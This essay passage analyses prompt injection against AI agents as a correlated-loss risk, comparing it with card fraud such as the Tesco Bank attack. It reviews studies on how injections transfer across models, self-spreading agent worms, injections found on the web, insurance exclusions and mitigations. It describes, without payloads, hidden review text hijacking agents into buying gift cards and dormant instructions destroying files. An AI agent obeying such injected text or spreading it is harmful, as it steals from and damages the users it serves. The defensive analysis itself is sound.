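Neither the prompt-injection results for Opus 5 nor OpenAI's account of its defences gives the number of real users whose agents attackers hijacked, or the amount those users lost. Cross attributes to IBM an estimate that the average breach from prompt injection costs $5.89 million. Even if that estimate is right, it can't be used as the damage figure for an ordinary agent, because an average over breaches leaves out hijackings that cost little or that nobody noticed. It also doesn't show how many actions agents completed safely.

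AI providers could measure exposure by counting how often their probes flag text that turns out to contain an attack. To estimate what the probes miss, they could audit a random sample of unflagged sessions. But if attacks reach one action in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 actions would contain only one on average, and successful hijackings would be far rarer. Providers would need to sample much more heavily from sessions in which the agent did something risky, then correct the estimate for that oversampling.

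Card companies sometimes let suspicious payments through to learn whether their models were right. An AI provider shouldn't do this with an email that might contain customer records. It could instead give the suspicious text to a copy of the agent with simulated tools and see what the copy tries to do. This would measure how often criminals' real attacks succeed, without exposing anyone's records. It still wouldn't measure the damage, which depends on what the attacker would have done with the information.

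## Independent card losses and a single exploit that works everywhere

An average loss doesn't show whether losses come a few at a time or all at once. Card fraud mostly hits a few customers every day, so the total changes little from year to year and a business can budget for it. Prompt injection could hit thousands of customers in one weekend, because many agents run on the same model and read the same web pages. Even if no attack followed for years and the average loss was the same, the business would need far more money in reserve to survive.

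### How correlation changes the reserve

Take a bank with *N* accounts, each with a probability *p* of suffering a fraud in a given period. Let ρ be the correlation between any two accounts. It is 0 if fraud on one account says nothing about fraud on another, and 1 if fraud always strikes both or neither. The variance of the number of accounts hit is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent accounts. The term in brackets adjusts this for the correlation between each account and the *N* − 1 others. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically differ from the average.

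With a million accounts and a fraud probability *p* of 0.001 per account, the bank expects 1,000 frauds. If the frauds are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, so the bank will rarely see more than 1,100. If the correlation ρ between each pair of accounts is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 3,160. Even a small correlation matters because a million accounts form half a trillion pairs. A correlation of one in a million would double the variance compared with independent frauds.

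A correlation of 0.01 could mean that a bank has no fraud in ten periods out of 11 and about 11,000 cases in the other. At $400 a case, its average loss is $400,000 per period, the same as with independent fraud. A reserve of $440,000 would nearly always cover the independent losses, but the bank with correlated losses needs about $4.4 million, and might need it in the first period.

Growth makes total losses more predictable, relative to their average, only for the bank with independent losses. With 100 times as many accounts, that bank's standard deviation falls from 3.2% of the average to 0.32%. If losses have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation stays at about 316% of the average.

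### Card losses that arrived together

Card losses aren't fully independent either. In 2013, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target. Criminals also use software to guess card numbers and test them with small payments. Signifyd, which sells fraud protection, claims that AI-driven card testing rose 175% in the first four months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to lawyers writing on Mondaq.

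Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Tesco Bank £16.4 million over a November 2016 attack. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2018), the attackers most likely used software to generate genuine debit card numbers. Six of a card's 16 digits identify the bank, nine identify the account, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. Tesco Bank issued numbers in batches of 50,000 and finished each batch before starting the next, so thousands of valid cards had consecutive numbers.

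If the bank had spread its cards across all billion possible account numbers, about one guess in 7,500 would have matched a card, assuming one card for each of its about 133,000 current accounts. In a batch that the bank had fully issued, every guess would have worked. The bank's system also accepted any future expiry date, and the attackers used a type of contactless payment with no limit on the value or number of transactions.

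The attack began with 579 test payments at 2:00 on a Saturday morning. Over about 48 hours, it affected 8,261 of the bank's 131,000 current accounts, or 6.3%. Even if fraud normally hit one account in 1,000 over a weekend, which is probably too high, and each case were independent, the expected number of affected accounts would be about 131, with a standard deviation of 11.

The bank responded badly. Staff emailed an inbox that nobody monitored at weekends, and they didn't reach the on-call fraud specialist until 21 hours after the attack began. The fraud team then tried to block the payments, most of which came from Brazil, but their rule used the code for the euro instead of the one for Brazil, and they didn't notice for several hours. Even the corrected rule missed some payments because the fraud system didn't check cards that the bank had already replaced.

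Visa had warned its members about this kind of payment a year earlier. Tesco Bank blocked it on credit cards but not on debit cards.

The attackers took £2.26 million, but the bank's net loss was £700,000, about 5% of the £13 million in outside fraud losses that its board was prepared to accept that year. The bank debited only 34 customers' accounts, for a total of £1,830, and repaid them within days. The losses were clearly correlated, yet the bank could easily afford them. (The fine was a different matter.)

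### Why the bank could afford it

Despite Tesco Bank's mistakes, its systems stopped almost 80% of the unauthorised payments. The delay between approval and settlement also helped. On more than 5,000 accounts, the approved payments did not go through in the end, for example because they never settled or because the merchant or acquirer reversed them. These cases probably explain part of the gap between the amount taken and the bank's net loss.

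The bank finally ended the attack by blocking all online and contactless debit payments for more than 13 hours. The block inconvenienced every customer who wanted to pay that way, but a bank can replace cards and restore service without permanent loss.

Issuers can also cancel stolen cards before thieves use them. When many cards show fraud, investigators look for a shop where all of them were used. If they find one, issuers can replace every other card used there.

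Thieves also need time to turn card numbers into cash, because they have to buy something with each card, receive it and sell it. A gang that could do this with 2,000 cards a day would need about 55 years to get through 40 million, and issuers would have cancelled nearly all of them long before then. The number of stolen cards therefore greatly overstates the likely loss.

### Why agents might fail together

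A stolen card number gives access to one account, but an attacker can reuse a working injection on many agents. If 200,000 agents a day read the reviews on a popular shopping site, and hidden text in one review hijacked 1% of them, that review would produce 2,000 hijackings a day with no further work by the attacker. The agents could even turn the theft into cash by buying gift cards and sending the codes to the attacker.

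The companies that run agents may also become central targets. The lawyers on Mondaq point out that an agent platform may hold payment credentials for many consumers, so a breach there could resemble one at a very large retailer.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that shared exposure breaks the usual assumption that failures are independent, but nobody seems to have measured ρ for hijacked agents in real use. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) found that pairs of models tended to fail the same programming problems, with an average correlation of 0.41. That figure can't stand in for the correlation between attacks on users, because it measures ordinary mistakes, and problems that are hard for one model are often hard for another. But a correlation between users even one-hundredth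 as large would raise the standard deviation in the million-account example from 32 to about 2,000.

### How far one injection travels

Public hacking competitions provide the most evidence on whether an attack on one model works on others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which attackers made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Successful attacks often worked on other models too, especially those from the same developer, which the paper says suggests a risk of "correlated failures across different AI systems". One attack template, with only the harmful request changed, worked on 45% to 58% of the behaviours tested on three Google models, and on 33% for two models from other companies. However, the competition included attacks typed directly into a chat as well as injections hidden in outside content.

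Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, studied only injections hidden in outside content. They took 2,679 successful attacks from Gray Swan's later competition and tried them again on all 13 of its models. (Models that can't read images skipped the attacks that required it.)

| Model the attacks had originally beaten | Success when tried on other models |
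|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant | 44% to 81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the easiest to attack | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Successful attacks usually transfer from strong models to weaker ones, but rarely from weak models to the strongest. Only 44 attacks in the set had beaten Opus 4.5, so the first row is based on a small sample.

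Dziemian and colleagues also found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This shows that a template can work across many scenarios and models with small edits, but not that a single fixed text would hijack every agent that came across it. The attackers could see the user's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, and someone writing a fake product review usually wouldn't have that information. Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had originally worked on.

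Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested more directly whether the same text can hijack different models. They used software to find strings that hijacked a small Qwen model, then tried them unchanged on other models. The strings worked 48% to 61% of the time on the original model, 22% to 36% on larger Qwen models, and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

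These strings were mostly gibberish built around a command. Another program wrote readable injections and practised on GPT-5 itself. A version designed for many tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time. In four independent tries, it succeeded at least once on 30% of the combinations of user task and attack goal. It never worked on travel bookings, which the program hadn't practised on.

An attacker who practises only on a small free model therefore seems unlikely to hijack every major agent. But an attacker can also pay for access to a leading model and practise on that. Newer models resist more attacks, but neither study shows whether the few attacks that still succeed against them are less likely to work on other models.

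Even users of the same model aren't equally exposed, because their agents do different jobs. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models without added defences. By one of its measures, attacks succeeded 15% of the time on average in a task about secure files, and 48% in a task that involved setting up the other software a program needs. Permissions also matter, because an injected instruction to make a payment can't take money through an agent that has no way to pay.

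Correlation can also lead developers to overestimate how informative their own tests are. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. The variance formula implies that a test with *n* attacks whose results have correlation ρ is only as informative about the average success rate as *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent attacks. At a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 attacks are about as informative as ten independent ones.

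### Injections that spread by themselves

A hijacked agent that can send messages might pass the injection to other agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits an earlier project, Morris II, with showing that self-copying prompts can spread through applications built on language models. Another project, Prompt Infection, showed that these prompts can pass directly from one model to another.

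*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-spreading injection on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. On a closed network, the attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models. It spread through up to five agents in a row but weakened along the way, mainly because the models reworded the text as they passed it on.

OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely. However, none of the public configurations the researchers examined enabled the controls needed to break the cycle.

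An outbreak grows if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. If 63% of attempts succeed, the outbreak grows when each infected agent contacts two others, infecting 1.26 on average, and dies out when each contacts only one, infecting 0.63. Matsuoka shows that two kinds of agent can keep an outbreak going together even if neither could alone. In his made-up example, the number of infections grows by a factor of 1.092 each round, but isolating agents and limiting what they store lowers the factor to 0.381. Starting from 1,000 infections, ten rounds would produce about 2,400 without these measures and almost certainly none with them.

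In Matsuoka's worst case, someone plants dormant instructions in many agents, a later message activates them, and the agents destroy both files and backups. Researchers have demonstrated these steps separately, but he found no public record of the complete sequence up to August 2026.

### Attacks on many users so far

Attackers have already placed injections where many agents could read them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes scans of the public web by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Forcepoint found one with complete instructions for a PayPal payment. It also found the same templates on several websites, which suggests that attackers share tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, and the scans did not measure how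 many agents obeyed the injections.

According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026), Microsoft found 31 companies using the same idea commercially. Their "Summarize with AI" buttons planted instructions in users' AI assistants, telling the assistants to trust or recommend the company. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts and said the method worked on assistants from several developers.

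In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop prompting AI agents for local data and operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The prompts were part of its anti-abuse measures. A large service that sends such prompts can reach many agents without breaking into any system.

Because users share a model, developers can also protect them all at once. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes a flaw in ChatGPT that let hidden text in an email steal data, stay in the assistant's memory and spread to others. The security company Radware discovered the flaw, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December 2025. Card networks have less control. Visa's warning could not protect Tesco Bank's debit cards until the bank changed its own rules. Similarly, people who run OpenClaw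 on their own computers must each switch on the sandbox.

A central fix limits the number of victims only if someone notices the attack quickly. If an injection hijacks 1,000 agents an hour, a fix after six hours leaves 6,000 victims and a fix after two days leaves 48,000. A fix also can't recover information the agents have already disclosed.

### How insurers treat the two kinds of loss

A bank has little reason to insure ordinary card fraud, because an insurer that expected to pay out $400,000 a year would charge that much plus its expenses and profit. The bank is better off paying predictable losses itself and buying insurance against rare, large ones. Crime policies generally cover theft and fraud, while cyber policies cover losses such as data breach costs. A policy usually has an aggregate limit, which is the most the insurer will pay in total over the policy period.

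Correlated claims can still ruin the insurer. Suppose it sells $10,000 of cover to each of 100,000 small firms, and one firm in 1,000 makes a full claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $1 million a year and will rarely pay more than $1.3 million. If all the firms use the same agent and one injection leads to full claims from 20% of them, it owes $200 million. The aggregate limits don't help, because each firm has claimed only once.

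The insurer could buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Under a contract covering losses from $5 million to $50 million, the reinsurer would pay $45 million and the insurer would still owe $155 million. If the reinsurer had sold the same contract to five such insurers, it would owe $225 million for one injection.

Older insurance policies often covered AI without naming it, according to the law firm Fenwick. A cyber policy, for instance, might pay for a data breach that involved an AI system. Insurers now sometimes cover AI explicitly, but more often they exclude it. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing AI exclusions to using them since January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording, released a set of them.

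The ISO exclusions apply to general liability policies, which cover harm a business causes to others. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that they are optional and that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. A narrower form, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. Another ISO form removes cover for injury and property damage from policies on a company's products and completed work. The definition of generative AI includes any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, so it would clearly cover a language-model agent.

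These exclusions matter more if an agent libels someone than if it sends the company's money to a criminal, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover a company's own stolen money. The company would claim for that loss under its crime or cyber policy, and the lawyers on Mondaq advise checking how those policies would apply. A clause written for an employee who is tricked into sending money might not cover a payment made by a hijacked agent.

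Insurance that explicitly covers AI would settle some of these doubts, but it wouldn't make the losses independent. The insurer could cap its total payments for any one flaw. With a $50 million cap, the 20,000 firms in the example would each receive $2,500 instead of $10,000. To set the cap sensibly, the insurer would need to know which model each customer's agent used.

### Limiting a shared failure

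A company that runs many agents needs a way to stop them all quickly. The lawyers on Mondaq suggest that companies decide in advance who can suspend a compromised agent's credentials and how fast. When losses are independent, the daily total normally varies little, so an attack is easier to spot. If a company usually sees about 1,000 frauds a day with a standard deviation of 32, a day with 1,200 is more than six standard deviations above average and should trigger an investigation. This check works only for harm that users report or the company can detect.

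Shutting down every agent would be costly if the alarm were false. The company could first block payments to new recipients and messages to unfamiliar addresses, while letting agents continue to read material and write drafts. Tesco Bank's failed rule shows why the company should test this block in advance and check that it works once switched on.

Staged release limits the damage from new weaknesses. If a company gives a new version of its agent to 1% of its one million users for the first week, a flaw in that version exposes 10,000 people instead of all one million. But this doesn't help with an old weakness that attackers have just discovered. Security fixes need to reach everyone in much less than a week, though testing them on a small group for even a few hours could catch one that breaks something.

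Another option is to spread users across different models, or have a second model check risky actions. This should help against attacks that work on only one family of models. It would probably help less against the best attacks, since those that beat Opus 4.5 in the competition worked on other models at least 44% of the time.

Finally, a company can limit total losses across all its users. A limit of $400 per user still allows a loss of $400 million if an attack reaches a million people. If agents normally send $2 million a day to first-time recipients, the company could pause such payments once they reach $3 million in a day and have staff examine them. An attack could then take at most $3 million a day this way, however many agents it hijacked. The limit would sometimes delay honest purchases on a busy shopping day. Criminals could also get around it by paying recipients that many customers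 had already paid, such as a large gift-card retailer, so the company would need a separate limit on gift cards.
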